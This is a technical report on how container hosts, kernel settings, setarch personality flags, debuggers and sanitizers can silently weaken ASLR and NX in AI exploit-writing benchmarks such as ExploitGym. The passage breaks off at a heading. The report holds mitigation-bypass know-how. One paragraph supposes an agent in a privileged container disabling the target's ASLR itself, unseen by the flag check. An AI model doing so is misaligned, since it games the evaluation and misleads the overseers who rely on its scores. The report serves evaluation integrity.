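# How containers, emulators and debuggers silently weaken exploit mitigations in test environments

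## Exploit mitigations and the layer that switches each one on

An exploit mitigation leaves a software bug in place but makes it harder for an attacker to use the bug to run code of their choosing. Compilers and operating systems have provided several mitigations by default for years. They matter to AI evaluation because researchers now measure whether AI agents can write working exploits, and usually run the vulnerable program inside a container, an emulator or a virtual machine, often with a debugger available. Any of these tools can remove a mitigation. If this happens without an error message, the agent is attacking a weaker program than the evaluator intended, and its success rate may overstate what it could do to a protected one.

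### Memory corruption and the protections against it

Languages such as C and C++ let a program write to memory without checking that the write stays inside the intended object. If a program copies 200 bytes of input into a 64-byte buffer, the last 136 bytes overwrite adjacent memory. On the stack, which holds a running function's local variables, that memory includes the return address, where execution continues once the function ends. On the heap, which holds longer-lived data, it may include pointers to functions. An attacker who controls the input can then redirect execution, but they still need to know a suitable target address, and there must be useful code at that address.

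NX ("no execute") marks data memory as non-executable, so instructions smuggled in with the input cannot run. Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program or its libraries, which requires knowing where that code is. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) hides its location by placing a program's memory regions at unpredictable addresses on each launch. Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* lists the regions on Linux: the stack, the shared libraries, the heap, the vDSO (a small library that the kernel maps into each process) and the program's own code. The program's own code moves only if the developer built it as a position-independent executable (PIE). Otherwise the linker fixes the code's address in advance, and anyone with a copy of the file can look it up, even under full ASLR.

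The compiler places a secret value, the stack canary, between a function's local variables and its return address, and adds code that checks the value just before the function returns. An overflow that runs through to the return address changes the canary, so the check fails and the program aborts. RELRO (relocation read-only) protects the tables of addresses through which a program calls library functions. It makes these tables read-only once they have been filled in at run time, so that a stray write cannot redirect a library call. Partial RELRO leaves some entries writable because the program fills them in on first use, while full RELRO fills in every entry at launch.

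An attacker can bypass ASLR without guessing. Each region moves as a block, so an exploit that reads one pointer into a library at run time can compute the position of everything else in that library. Reading such a pointer is called an address leak, and an exploit doesn't need one where ASLR is missing.

### Which layer supplies what

Most of these protections have two halves: something in the file, which the build produces, and something that happens when the program runs.

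| Protection | Build-time half | Run-time half | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASLR (stack, libraries, heap) | None | Kernel chooses the addresses | Kernel setting; per-process flag, often from a debugger or launcher; emulator with its own memory layout; snapshot or fork server that repeats one layout |
| PIE | Compiler and linker produce movable code | Kernel chooses the load address | Build without the PIE options; anything that removes ASLR |
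| NX | Linker writes a stack marking into the file | Kernel sets page permissions; processor enforces them | Linker option; compatibility flag on the process; emulator that ignores the permission |
| Stack canary | Compiler inserts the checks | C library sets the secret from random bytes that the kernel passes in | Build without the option; predictable random bytes; fork server that reuses one secret |
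| RELRO | Linker marks the tables | Program loader makes them read-only | Build without the option; loader or emulator that skips the step |

The term "loader" can refer to two pieces of software. One is the kernel routine that reads an executable in ELF, the standard Linux format, and maps it into memory. The other ships with the C library, runs in user space, and then brings in the shared libraries. In *binfmt elf*, the source file of the kernel's routine, the kernel adds a random offset to a PIE program's load address, and the libraries go into a region whose base the kernel has already randomized. Ubuntu describes this differently, saying that the kernel randomizes the stack and heap while the user-space loader randomizes the executable and its libraries. The difference matters to an evaluator because all of this randomization depends on one decision in the kernel, and if the kernel leaves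 randomization off, nothing in user space makes up for it.

A binary can therefore carry every compile-time marking and still run unprotected. PIE is the clearest example, since it makes code movable but does not move it. Before Kosina's *binfmt_elf*, a change to that same kernel routine, the kernel killed certain PIE programs at launch if the administrator had switched randomization off. With the fix, the kernel runs them as if it did not support code randomization at all. That was the right repair for users, but it also replaced an obvious failure with a normal launch at a predictable address.

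On some processors, Linux lacks the run-time half of address randomization. The kernel's feature list for version 6.16 still marks randomization of the stack, heap and program image as "TODO" for alpha, m68k, microblaze and a few others, though arm, arm64, mips and powerpc have it.

### The kernel's decision at program launch

Linux settles the matter afresh each time a program starts. The steps that bear on mitigations come in this order in *binfmt elf*:

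1. The kernel reads the file's headers. A stack marking that includes execute permission gives the program an executable stack; a marking without it gives a non-executable one.
2. The kernel discards the old program image of the process. From here on it can no longer hand an error back to the code that asked for the launch.
3. If the processor type and the stack marking call for it, the kernel sets `READ_IMPLIES_EXEC`, a compatibility flag under which readable memory is also executable. For such a process NX is largely gone.
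4. The kernel reads `randomize_va_space`, a setting that applies to the whole kernel, and looks at the process's personality flags, which are per-process settings that child processes inherit. If the setting is not zero and the flag `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE` is absent, the kernel marks the process for randomization.
5. The kernel places the stack and chooses the base address for libraries, adding random offsets only if the process has that mark.
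6. The kernel loads the program. A fixed-address program goes where its headers direct. A PIE program goes to a standard base address, plus a random offset if the process has the mark.
7. The kernel places the heap, with a random offset only if the process has the mark and the setting is greater than 1.

Step 4 reduces to a single condition:

randomize = (`randomize_va_space` ≠ 0) AND (`ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE` is not set)

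The code has no branch for when the condition fails, so the kernel leaves the mark off, the later steps add no offset, and the program starts normally, with no warning. Canaries and RELRO stay in force, as does NX unless step 3 has undone it. This makes the loss harder to spot, because a program that still aborts on a smashed canary looks well protected.

Linux randomizes a process's address space only if `randomize_va_space` is nonzero and the process does not have the `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE` flag. Ubuntu describes ASLR as "controlled system-wide" by `randomize_va_space`, which is true only of the first condition. A process that inherits the flag from whatever launched it runs without randomization even when the setting is 2. A process without the flag also gets no randomization when the setting is 0, and a container shares the host's setting.

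The Linux kernel's documentation defines three values:

- **0** turns randomization off. It is the default on processors without support and on kernels that start with the boot parameter `norandmaps`.
- **1** randomizes the stack, the libraries, the vDSO and the code of PIE programs.
- **2** adds the heap. It is the default unless whoever built the kernel enabled `CONFIG_COMPAT_BRK`, an option for very old software (the documentation's example is a C library from 1996), in which case the default is 1.

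Value 1 gives weaker protection to a program that is not PIE. The heap has no random offset of its own, so it begins directly after the program's data. In a PIE program the heap still moves with the code, but a non-PIE program loads at a fixed address, so an attacker can use the file to work out where the heap starts.

The setting can also change between launches. In *ELF*, Dobriyan made the kernel read it exactly once per launch, because an administrator can change it at any moment and two reads might return different values. A process keeps the layout it received at launch, so the current value is not evidence about a target that started before the last change.

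### How much randomness: entropy

Entropy is the number of random bits in an address, and *b* bits give 2^*b* equally likely positions. If the layout stays the same between tries, an attacker who can keep guessing after each crash needs about 2^*b*/2 guesses on average. If each restart picks a new layout, a failed guess doesn't eliminate any positions, and the average rises to 2^*b*.

*Allow customizable random offset to mmap_base address* (Cashman, 2015) describes an Android media service that restarted at most once every five seconds. ASLR was on in both cases it compared, but with 8 bits of randomness an attack took 128 tries on average, or just over ten minutes, while with 16 bits it would take 32,768 tries and more than 45 hours. Those counts are half the number of possible positions, so both times would double if each restart picked a new random offset.

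Cashman's changes made the number of random bits adjustable through a setting named `vm.mmap_rnd_bits`, with a separate setting for 32-bit programs on 64-bit kernels. These settings apply to the base address for libraries and, through the same function, the load address of PIE code. The kernel chooses the stack and heap offsets separately. According to Cashman, each architecture sets a minimum and a maximum. Cashman's *x86* gives the old built-in value as the minimum on x86. The arm64 figures below come from the Linux kernel's configuration file for that architecture.

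| Processor and page size | 64-bit programs: default bits (maximum) | 32-bit programs: default bits (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| x86, 4 KB | 28 (32) | 8 (16) |
| arm64, 4 KB | 18 (33) | 11 (16) |
| arm64, 16 KB | 16 (31) | 9 (16) |
| arm64, 64 KB | 14 (29) | 7 (16) |

The arm64 maxima assume 48-bit addresses. For 52-bit addresses, an oversight had kept the maximum at 18 until Dulęba (2025) corrected it in *arm64*. The values in the default column vary widely. With unmodified kernels, moving an unchanged 64-bit test from an x86 server to an arm64 machine with 4 KB pages reduces the number of possible positions from about 268 million to about 262,000, a factor of 1,024.

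Library addresses can be less random than the default figure suggests, and the value of `randomize_va_space` does not show the loss. Aquini (2024), in *mm*, described a regression in which the kernel had begun to align some library mappings to large pages, on 21-bit boundaries instead of the usual 12-bit ones. This removes nine bits of randomness, so a 64-bit library on x86 drops from 28 bits to 19. A 32-bit library has only 8 bits to begin with, a range of 1 MB, so rounding to steps of 2 MB leaves practically no choice of address. Aquini writes that the change "breaks ASLR completely for 32-bit libraries".

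Aquini's remedy was a build option that raised the number of bits to the maximum. Torvalds, who leads kernel development, removed it in June 2024, writing that "in no case should this be a kernel config option", and the default stayed at each architecture's minimum. Distributions set their own values. An Arch Linux user reported in *6.14.7.arch2-1* that a new kernel configuration had fallen from 32 and 16 bits to 28 and 8, and described the higher pair as the hardened setting that many distributions use. Yet Arch Linux's *Default to maximum amount of ASLR bits*, a patch for its long-term kernel, raises the default to the maximum. Knowing that a named distribution has ASLR enabled is therefore not enough to determine the entropy, which an evaluator has to read from the kernel that ran the test.

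### The parts of an exploitation test

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, and its setup is a useful model. The agent works in a Docker container with the vulnerable program's source code, the compiled binaries, a launch script and an input that triggers the bug. The target is the running vulnerable program that the agent is asked to exploit. For ordinary programs, it runs in a separate container under an unprivileged account. For bugs in the Linux kernel, it is a virtual machine that starts anew for each connection. A controller resets the target on request. The harness is the software that launches the target, runs the agent and scores the result.

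Grading first checks whether the agent obtained the flag, a freshly generated secret in the target's environment that the agent can get only by executing code it has no right to execute. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the intended bug. Neither step tests whether the target's protections were on, so an exploit can pass even if the process's memory layout was not randomized.

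The mitigations on the target matter more than those on the agent's own copy of the program. An agent may run its copy in a debugger with address randomization off, and may waste time if the target behaves differently, but how to interpret a success depends on the mitigations active in the process that held the flag.

Wang and colleagues turn mitigations off deliberately. They switch ASLR on or off in the operating system, and recompile the ordinary programs with or without canaries and PIE. Their main results come from runs with the mitigations off. They then repeat the successful tasks with the mitigations on and report both sets of results. There is nothing wrong with disabling mitigations this way, since the comparison measures their effect and readers know which condition each number belongs to.

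Silent weakening is the loss of a protection that the evaluator believes is on, without an error that stops the run. The target may be in exactly the same state as in a disclosed no-ASLR run, but the result is recorded as "ASLR on". This can happen even in a careful design with explicit toggles, because that label is correct only if the condition in step 4 held when the target started. From here on, this report covers only silent weakening.

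## Kernel settings that a container shares with its host

A container has no `randomize_va_space` setting of its own, so it uses the host's value. A container image can determine a target's compiler flags and library versions, but not whether ASLR is on.

### One kernel, some private settings

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the host's kernel isolates from other processes. Containers on one host share a kernel, whereas conventional virtual machines each hold their own copy of an operating system, as McDonough, Gao and colleagues note in *TORPEDO* (2022). Docker's default runtime works this way, but a few others, such as Google's gVisor, put their own kernel-like layer between the container and the host's kernel.

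Much of a container's isolation comes from two kernel features. Control groups limit how much processor time and memory the container can use. Namespaces give it a private copy of resources the whole machine would otherwise share, such as network interfaces.

Linux exposes its adjustable settings, called sysctls, as files under `/proc/sys`. A sysctl is "namespaced" if each namespace holds its own value. The documentation for Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of machines, lists the namespaced sysctls: the settings for shared memory, semaphores and message queues, and most network settings. `kernel.randomize_va_space` is not on the list. The `kernel.` prefix doesn't show whether a sysctl is namespaced, since `kernel.shmmax` (the largest allowed block of shared memory) is. The two differ because a container can have its own shared memory and network, each with its own settings,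 but Linux has no namespace for how the kernel lays out address spaces.

An image cannot carry the setting, because the setting is a value in the running kernel and an image holds only files and instructions for starting a program. In *cannot run sysctl command in dockerfile*, neorus describes trying to build an image for a lab exercise. Its Dockerfile (the recipe from which Docker builds an image) included a command to set `randomize_va_space` to 0, and the build stopped with the error "Read-only file system". If the command had succeeded, it would have changed the setting on the machine that built the image, and anyone who later downloaded the image would still have had their own machine's value.

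That error appears only when someone tries to change the setting. An evaluator who assumes that ASLR is on has no reason to try, so the same image can run with ASLR on one host and without it on another, with no error on either.

Hosts can end up with different ASLR settings for ordinary reasons. In *how to disable linux space randomization via dockerfile*, Jas wanted to use the debugger gdb inside a container and hit the same read-only error. One answer suggested writing 0 on the host, "not in docker", which works but also disables ASLR for every other container that starts on the machine afterwards. Another suggested `setarch`, which affects only the program it launches. According to Ubuntu, a direct write like this is temporary, and a value survives a reboot only if it is in a file under `/etc/sysctl.d/`. Two hosts with identical configuration files can therefore have different values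 until someone restarts the one that was changed.

### What Docker and Kubernetes allow

The read-only error is deliberate. systemd's *Container Interface*, a guide for developers of container software, recommends mounting `/proc/sys` read-only so that a container cannot change the host kernel's configuration. It makes an exception for `/proc/sys/net` when the container has its own network namespace. Docker follows the same practice by default. A process in an ordinary container can therefore read the host's value but not change it.

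Docker also officially supports changing kernel settings through its `--sysctl` option. Docker's *Add support for setting sysctls*, the change that introduced the option, restricts it to namespaced sysctls and excludes any that would also modify the host. Podman, a widely used alternative to Docker, accepts a short list of shared-memory, semaphore and message-queue settings, plus those beginning with `net.`. If a container shares the host's network, Podman also rejects the `net.` settings, because the container has no private copy to change.

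Kubernetes, which groups containers into pods and runs the pods on machines called nodes, applies a stricter test. It classifies a sysctl as safe only if setting it for one pod cannot affect any other pod on the node. Administrators can permit unsafe sysctls only if they are namespaced, which excludes `randomize_va_space`. To set sysctls that are not namespaced, administrators must configure each node's operating system or run privileged containers on the nodes.

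| Attempt to change `randomize_va_space` | What happens |
|---|---|
| Command in a Dockerfile | Build stops with a read-only error |
| Docker's or Podman's `--sysctl` option | Not accepted |
| Setting in a Kubernetes pod's specification | Not accepted |
| Kubernetes's node-wide defaults for pods (experimental in version 1.37) | The node's Kubernetes agent does not start |
| Write from a privileged container | Succeeds, for the whole machine |
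| Write on the host | Succeeds, for the whole machine |

The first four rows don't distort a measurement as long as someone sees the error. If a start script carries on after a failed write, the task's author may believe that ASLR is off while the target runs with it on, and the agent then faces a harder task than the label indicates.

The main gap is privileged containers, which Docker and Podman start with most of their isolation removed when the user passes the `--privileged` flag. Red Hat's *privileged flag container engines* compares the two modes by listing a container's mounts. Several kernel file systems are read-only by default, but none are with `--privileged`. This is usually why people use the flag, since it lets processes inside the container modify the kernel. Docker also has a narrower option that removes the protection of these system paths but keeps the rest of the isolation.

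Containers commonly change kernel settings on their host, usually for reasons unrelated to ASLR. Customers of DigitalOcean's managed Kubernetes service cannot log in to their nodes to change settings, so DigitalOcean (2022) suggests using a privileged init container, which runs before a pod's main program starts. It notes that this also works for sysctls without a namespace. The documentation for Big Bang, a software platform of the US Department of Defense, describes the same method for the search engine Elasticsearch, which needs a higher limit on the number of memory mappings. It recommends setting the value directly on the nodes and using the init container only where that isn't possible. Raising this limit does little harm to other containers on the node, but a start script can use the same method to set `randomize_va_space` to 0, which turns off ASLR for them too.

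### How one task could change the results of others

The example below is hypothetical and is not based on a documented case from a public benchmark or challenge repository, but its elements are real. In neorus's lab image, an exercise author tried to switch off ASLR from within the image, and a start script would succeed in doing so if the container ran in privileged mode.

Suppose a harness runs 100 tasks on one machine, two at a time, in numerical order. The machine starts with `randomize_va_space` at 2, and the evaluator records every result as "ASLR on". Task 30, originally a classroom exercise, runs in a privileged container, and its start script sets `randomize_va_space` to 0 so that students get the same addresses on each run.

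| Time | Event | Host's value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Tasks 1 and 2 start | 2 | Their targets have full ASLR |
| 11:20 | Task 29 starts | 2 | Its target has full ASLR |
| 11:30 | Task 30's script writes 0 | 0 | Task 29's target keeps the layout it has |
| 11:40 | Task 29's agent asks for a reset | 0 | Its new target has no ASLR |
| 11:50 | The harness deletes task 30's container | 0 | The value stays |
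| 11:51 onwards | Tasks 31 to 100 run | 0 | None of their targets has ASLR |
| Next day | Someone reboots the machine | 2 | New targets have full ASLR again |

Task 29 loses ASLR halfway through, seventy later tasks run without it, and no step produces an error. Deleting the container doesn't help, because the setting belongs to the host's kernel. The reboot then resets the value to 2, so anyone who investigates a surprising score the next day finds ASLR fully enabled.

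Shuffling the tasks would make the problem even harder to notice. If one task out of many writes 0 and the harness runs them one after another in random order, on average half of the others run after it. With *m* such tasks on the machine, the expected share of other tasks that run after the first write is *m*/(*m* + 1), so three such tasks would affect 75 percent of the others on average. The set of tasks that lose ASLR changes from run to run, and an evaluator could easily mistake the resulting score differences for ordinary variation in the agent's performance.

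Saving the old value and restoring it afterwards is an unreliable fix when tasks overlap. Suppose task A reads 2, saves it and writes 0. Task B then starts, reads 0, saves that and writes 0 again. When A finishes, it restores 2, which turns ASLR on for any target that B launches later, although B was meant to run without it. When B finishes, it restores its saved 0, which leaves ASLR off for the whole machine.

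The agent could also change the setting itself. If an evaluator runs the agent in a privileged container, perhaps to get a debugger working, and the target is on the same host, the agent can turn off the target's ASLR without interacting with the target. A check for a captured flag would not detect this, but a reviewer might notice it if the command appears in the record of the attempt.

Separate machines solve most of this. Kubernetes recommends marking nodes that have special sysctl settings with a "taint", which keeps away every pod that does not tolerate it. Tasks that need ASLR off can then run on their own nodes. The US government's security guide for OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, also checks ASLR on each node. Under its rule, which STIG View reproduces in *Red Hat Enterprise Linux CoreOS (RHCOS) must implement ASLR*, an auditor reads `randomize_va_space` on every node,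 counts any value but 2 as a failure, and corrects it in the node's configuration. However, a privileged container can still change the value after the audit.

### Fewer random bits: `vm.mmap_rnd_bits`

A host can also weaken ASLR without turning it off, by lowering `vm.mmap_rnd_bits`, which sets the number of random bits. This setting is not on Kubernetes's list of namespaced sysctls either. `randomize_va_space` stays at 2, so an audit like the OpenShift one would still pass.

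Developers have lowered this number on many machines to avoid conflicts with sanitizers, not for security testing. Sanitizers are debugging tools that the compiler builds into a program to catch memory errors and similar bugs as they happen. They reserve large, fixed parts of the address space for their own records, and the program's memory can overlap those parts if it is placed somewhere unexpected.

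Andric's *ThreadSanitizer* describes such a collision after a routine Ubuntu kernel update. Programs built with ThreadSanitizer, which looks for unsafe access to shared data, exited at once with the message "unexpected memory mapping". Andric found that the update had raised `vm.mmap_rnd_bits` from 28 to 32. Setting it back to 28 fixed the problem but, as Andric noted, gave up the benefit of the increase. Andric's arm64 machines were not affected.

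The same change reached GitHub's build machines, where many open-source projects test their code, in March 2024. Ilya Maximets reported that the new machine image used 32 bits of randomness and that older versions of AddressSanitizer crashed on it, in a message quoted by Conole (2024) on the mailing list of the networking project DPDK. Maximets's patch set the number to 28 as a temporary measure until GitHub fixed its images. Philippe, writing on the Git project's mailing list, found that GitHub had already added a workaround to the process that generates the images. After that, a project could be running on a machine with reduced randomness even if nothing in its own files mentioned it.

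Some projects ask people to lower this value on their own computers. *ci* (2025), a change to the testing instructions of the Bitcoin Core software, tells developers who run its Docker-based tests locally that they may first need to set it to 28. The tests run in containers, but the command changes the setting on the developer's machine, so any exploitation test on that machine also uses the lower value. Code Intelligence, a company that makes software-testing tools, recommends 28 or 30 for older compilers in *Troubleshooting* and warns that operating system updates may reset the value.

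The reduction would probably distort a success rate very little for 64-bit programs on x86. Going from 32 bits to 28, the minimum this setting allows on x86, cuts the number of positions by a factor of 16. An attacker who makes one guess per second against an unchanging layout would need about four years on average instead of 68, and both are far longer than a test that lasts hours. The reduction removes the highest random bits, so an attack that needs to guess only the low end of an address has the same odds at 28 as at 32.

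It matters more on arm64 with 4 KB pages, where the setting can go as low as 18 bits. At 20 guesses per second against an unchanging layout, an attack would then succeed after about 1.8 hours on average. 32-bit programs have a separate setting, `vm.mmap_rnd_compat_bits`. It was 16 on the GitHub machines, and the commands people used to get their sanitizers working again did not change it. At the x86 minimum of 8, a 32-bit library has only 256 possible positions, which an agent can try in minutes.

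ThreadSanitizer can disable ASLR altogether. According to Andric, newer versions work with up to 30 random bits, and above that they relaunch the program with ASLR disabled if they can. If the evaluator left ThreadSanitizer in the build, the host's strongest ASLR setting can therefore leave the target with no randomization.

### Docker Desktop's hidden kernel

Linux containers need a Linux kernel, which macOS does not have. Docker Desktop, the version of Docker that most people install on Mac and Windows computers, therefore runs a Linux virtual machine in the background and starts the containers inside it. That virtual machine is the containers' host. Its kernel holds the values of `randomize_va_space` and `vm.mmap_rnd_bits`, and the security settings of macOS or Windows do not affect either.

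It is easiest to check the wrong kernel on Linux, where Docker Desktop also runs containers in a virtual machine. An evaluator who reads `/proc/sys/kernel/randomize_va_space` in a host terminal and sees 2 has read the host kernel's setting, but the containers use the virtual machine's kernel. Reading the same file from inside a container gives the setting that applies there.

On Windows, Docker Desktop usually relies on WSL 2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs, and all Linux distributions under WSL 2 share one kernel. Someone who turns off ASLR in an Ubuntu window for a course also turns it off for their Docker containers, at least until WSL restarts. On a Mac with an Apple processor, the hidden kernel is arm64 and by default uses fewer random bits for ASLR than an x86 server does. A task can therefore be noticeably easier to brute-force on its author's Mac than on the machine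 that produces the published score.

### How ExploitGym switches ASLR

In ExploitGym, V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) runs in a container, like the ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues write that they "toggle ASLR at the OS level" for these targets. They do not name the mechanism, and at least two would fit this description.

If the host's `randomize_va_space` controls ASLR, runs with ASLR on and runs with it off cannot safely share a machine at the same time, for the reasons in the example above. If the launcher instead sets a flag on each target process just before starting the program, both kinds of run could share a machine, though Docker's default system call filter may interfere with setting the flag.

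The choice matters because many agents could share a machine. Wang and colleagues used hosts with 96 to 384 logical processors and limited each agent's container to four, so even the smallest host had enough for 24 agents at once. The runs with mitigations on came after those with mitigations off, so the two would have been easy to keep separate. But if they used the host's setting, they had to change it back on every machine between the two rounds. A machine left at 0 would have run the second round's programs without randomization, even though they were compiled with canaries and PIE, and inspecting the binaries would not have revealed the problem.

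Some evidence suggests that ASLR stayed on for at least some targets. Wang and colleagues report that agents in the second round got past ASLR by overwriting only part of a pointer and by guessing its low bits. Neither technique is needed when addresses are the same on every launch, so some of those targets must have had randomized addresses. They also describe a V8 exploit that stopped working once they restored the defenses, but they restored V8's sandboxes along with ASLR, so that failure is weaker evidence about ASLR alone.

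The kernel tasks do not have this problem. They use two switches, a boot option that turns off randomization of the kernel's address and a sysctl that controls whether unprivileged users can create user namespaces. Both apply within a virtual machine that serves a single connection, so a value set for one task cannot affect another. For the containerized tasks, anyone who reruns the benchmark should check the launch code to see which mechanism it uses before running tasks with different settings on one host. If it uses `randomize_va_space`, each setting needs its own machines, or at least its own time slot with the value checked at the start of every target.

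## Personality flags and setarch: protections lost by inheritance

Checking `randomize_va_space` on every node won't reveal a target that inherited `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE`, because that flag applies per process, not per machine.

### The system call and the command

Linux keeps a 32-bit number called the personality for each process. According to the Linux manual page *personality(2)*, its original purpose was to provide limited support for programs compiled for other Unix-like systems. The lowest byte selects which kind of system the kernel imitates. The other three bytes hold flags that reproduce old or processor-specific quirks, and some of these flags disable modern protections.

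A program changes its own personality by passing a complete new value to the `personality` system call, which needs no special privileges. Passing 0xffffffff returns the current value without changing it.

Four flags affect exploit mitigations. Their numeric values come from a copy of the kernel's header file kept by the Yocto Project, which builds Linux systems for embedded devices.

| Flag | Value | Since Linux | Effect |
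|---|---|---|---|
| `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE` | 0x0040000 | 2.6.12 | Turns ASLR off |
| `READ_IMPLIES_EXEC` | 0x0400000 | 2.6.8 | Makes readable memory executable too |
| `ADDR_COMPAT_LAYOUT` | 0x0200000 | 2.6.9 | Selects an older memory layout |
| `MMAP_PAGE_ZERO` | 0x0100000 | 2.4.0 | Maps memory at address zero, so some null-pointer bugs no longer crash |

Most people set these flags with `setarch`, a standard command that changes the personality and then starts another program. Arch Linux's *SETARCH(8)* lists `-R`, `-X`, `-L` and `-Z` for the four flags in the table, in that order. `setarch` can also make a program see a different processor type, but since version 2.33 the processor type has been optional, so `setarch -R ./target` is enough to start a target without ASLR. If the user names no program, `setarch` starts a shell. It can also print the flags of a running process, which is useful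 for checking a target.

### One flag in a process tree

Linux starts a program in two steps. A fork copies an existing process, including its memory layout and personality. An exec then replaces the program in the copy and gives it a new layout. Neither step clears `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE`. Setting the flag does not change the layout of a running process, but it affects every program that the process or its descendants start afterwards.

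Suppose a task's author added `setarch -R` to a start script during development to get the same addresses on each run, and forgot to remove it. The script starts a small server that launches a fresh copy of the target for each connection.

| Step | `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE` | Memory layout | `randomize_va_space` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start script runs | Off | Random | 2 |
| `setarch` sets the flag on itself | On | Still random | 2 |
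| `setarch` execs the server | On | Fixed | 2 |
| Server forks for a connection | On | Copy of the server's | 2 |
| The forked process execs the target | On | Fixed, the same for every connection | 2 |
| Target starts a helper program | On | Fixed | 2 |

The command that caused the problem ran in what is now the target's parent process, but it left no trace there because the server replaced it. Someone who inspects the target's binary, its command line and the kernel setting will find nothing wrong.

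A wrapper affects more processes when it is applied higher in the process tree. *launch-bash-without-aslr* (JElchison, 2017) is a script that opens a shell in which all child processes run without ASLR, for practising on security competition problems. When the user leaves that shell, the script prints "ASLR re-enabled". Commands the user types next do run with ASLR, but a server started from the wrapped shell and left running keeps the flag that disables it, and so does everything the server launches. If someone starts a test harness from such a shell, every target that descends from the harness loses ASLR. No outside command can clear the flag while the server runs, because a process can change only its own personality. `setarch` accepts another process's ID only to display that process's personality.

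Debuggers are the other common source of the flag. Cook (2010) noted that since version 7, gdb had set the flag on programs it starts.

### Programs for which the kernel clears the flag

A setuid program, such as `sudo`, runs with the rights of the file's owner instead of those of the user who starts it. If personality flags survived its launch, any local user could start it without ASLR and then attack it to gain the owner's rights. The kernel therefore clears dangerous flags when it launches a setuid program, or a setgid program, which gains a group's rights. It does this before deciding whether to randomize the program's addresses, so the program starts with random ones.

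At first this covered only `READ_IMPLIES_EXEC` and `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE`. Tinnes and Ormandy added the other two flags in the table above in *personality handling*. Their greater concern was `MMAP_PAGE_ZERO`, which could make a null-pointer bug in a setuid program exploitable. The current Linux kernel header includes all four. A later kernel change, *exec*, also clears them for a program that gains file capabilities, which are individual administrator privileges attached to a file.

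None of this protects an ordinary network-served target. Such a target is usually a plain file that runs under an unprivileged account, like the ordinary programs in ExploitGym, so it gains no rights at launch. A launcher that starts as the administrator and switches to that account gives up rights, and the kernel doesn't clear any flags when that happens. The rule protects a privileged program from the user who starts it, but in an exploitation test the evaluator's launcher starts the target and the attacker connects later.

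The rule makes the order of commands matter. `setarch -R sudo -u player ./target` runs the target with ASLR, because launching `sudo` clears the flag and the target inherits the cleared state, while `sudo -u player setarch -R ./target` runs it without ASLR. If an author used the first command intending to turn ASLR off, the task would be harder for agents than its label indicates.

Even a setuid target can keep its inherited personality flags in a hardened container. The example pod in Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* sets `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false`, which makes the kernel ignore setuid bits. The target then gains no privileges when it starts, so the kernel doesn't clear the flags.

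### READ_IMPLIES_EXEC and the missing stack marking

The `READ_IMPLIES_EXEC` flag largely undoes NX. Evaluators rarely set it on purpose. More often, the kernel sets it because of the stack marking in the executable file.

Old compilers and linkers wrote no marking, so the kernel treated an unmarked program as one that predated NX and might need to run code from any readable memory. That was reasonable, but for many years the kernel did the same for files explicitly marked as needing an executable stack. These files lost NX on their heap and other data too, even though the marking concerned only the stack. A single piece of hand-written assembly code without a marking could cause this, since it can lead the linker to mark the whole program as needing an executable stack.

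In 2020, kernel developer Kees Cook separated the two cases in a series of patches to `binfmt_elf` and the related processor-specific files. The patches became part of Linux 5.8.

| Program | Stack marking in the file | Executable data before Linux 5.8 | Executable data from Linux 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, on x86-64 or arm64 | Missing | All readable memory | None |
| 64-bit, on x86-64 or arm64 | Executable | All readable memory | Stack |
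| 32-bit, on x86 or arm with NX | Missing | All readable memory | All readable memory |
| 32-bit, on x86 or arm with NX | Executable | All readable memory | Stack |
| Any of these | Non-executable | None | None |

("None" leaves out memory that the program itself asks to make executable, as a JavaScript engine does for the code it generates.)

The same container image can therefore have different protections on two hosts. Take a 64-bit target whose file is marked as needing an executable stack. An agent can place instructions in the target's heap and run them there on a host with Ubuntu 20.04's original 5.4 kernel. It can't do this on a Debian 11 host with kernel 5.10, although the stack is executable on both. A 32-bit target with no marking has effectively no NX protection on either host, and fixing that requires rebuilding the program rather than updating the kernel.

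The flag can also be inherited, but less often than `ADDR_NO_RANDOMIZE`. On x86-64, the kernel clears it whenever a 64-bit program starts, so `setarch -X` has no effect on a 64-bit x86 target. This "overwrites user setup", according to a code comment quoted in the mailing-list discussion *x86_64*.

On arm64, 64-bit children inherited the flag until 2017, when Dong added the same clearing step. According to the patch description, files that didn't need an executable stack could get one anyway. The patch kept inheritance for 32-bit programs on arm64 to match the behavior of 32-bit arm kernels. The remaining risk is to a 32-bit target started by a 32-bit launcher. If the launcher's file has no stack marking, the target can lose NX on its heap even if its own file is marked correctly.

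### The legacy layout and unlimited stacks

Linux normally leaves a gap below the stack for it to grow into, then places shared libraries below that gap, working downwards. The legacy layout, selected by the `ADDR_COMPAT_LAYOUT` flag, starts at a lower address and works upwards. On kernels affected by the flaw described here, an unlimited stack size also selected the legacy layout, because the kernel had no limit from which to calculate the gap.

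The legacy layout used to start at the same address every time for 32-bit x86 programs. Tinnes and Ormandy wrote that the flag in practice disabled most ASLR there and that "only the stack will remain randomized". This was one of their reasons for clearing the flag on setuid programs, but clearing it does not change the stack limit. In *CVE-2016-3672*, Marco and Ripoll (2016) fixed what they called an old and well-known weakness that let any user who could run 32-bit programs on an x86 machine turn off ASLR by setting the stack limit to unlimited. Their test also covered 32-bit programs on 64-bit machines.

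*CVE-2016-3672 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists kernels up to 4.5.2 as affected. A distribution's kernel may have stayed vulnerable for longer. Nemec's Red Hat bug report, *CVE-2016-3672 kernel* (2016), links to updates from April 2018, two years after the fix.

The line `ulimit -s unlimited` in a start script looks like a performance setting, but on 32-bit x86 targets with old kernels, and only there, it can remove most of the address randomization. An evaluator is most likely to have that combination after rebuilding an old vulnerability in a virtual machine with a kernel from the same period. Child processes inherit the stack limit just as they inherit personality flags, so the line affects everything the script starts. Docker's default system call filter blocks the dangerous personality flags but lets programs change their resource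 limits.

### Docker's rule, value by value

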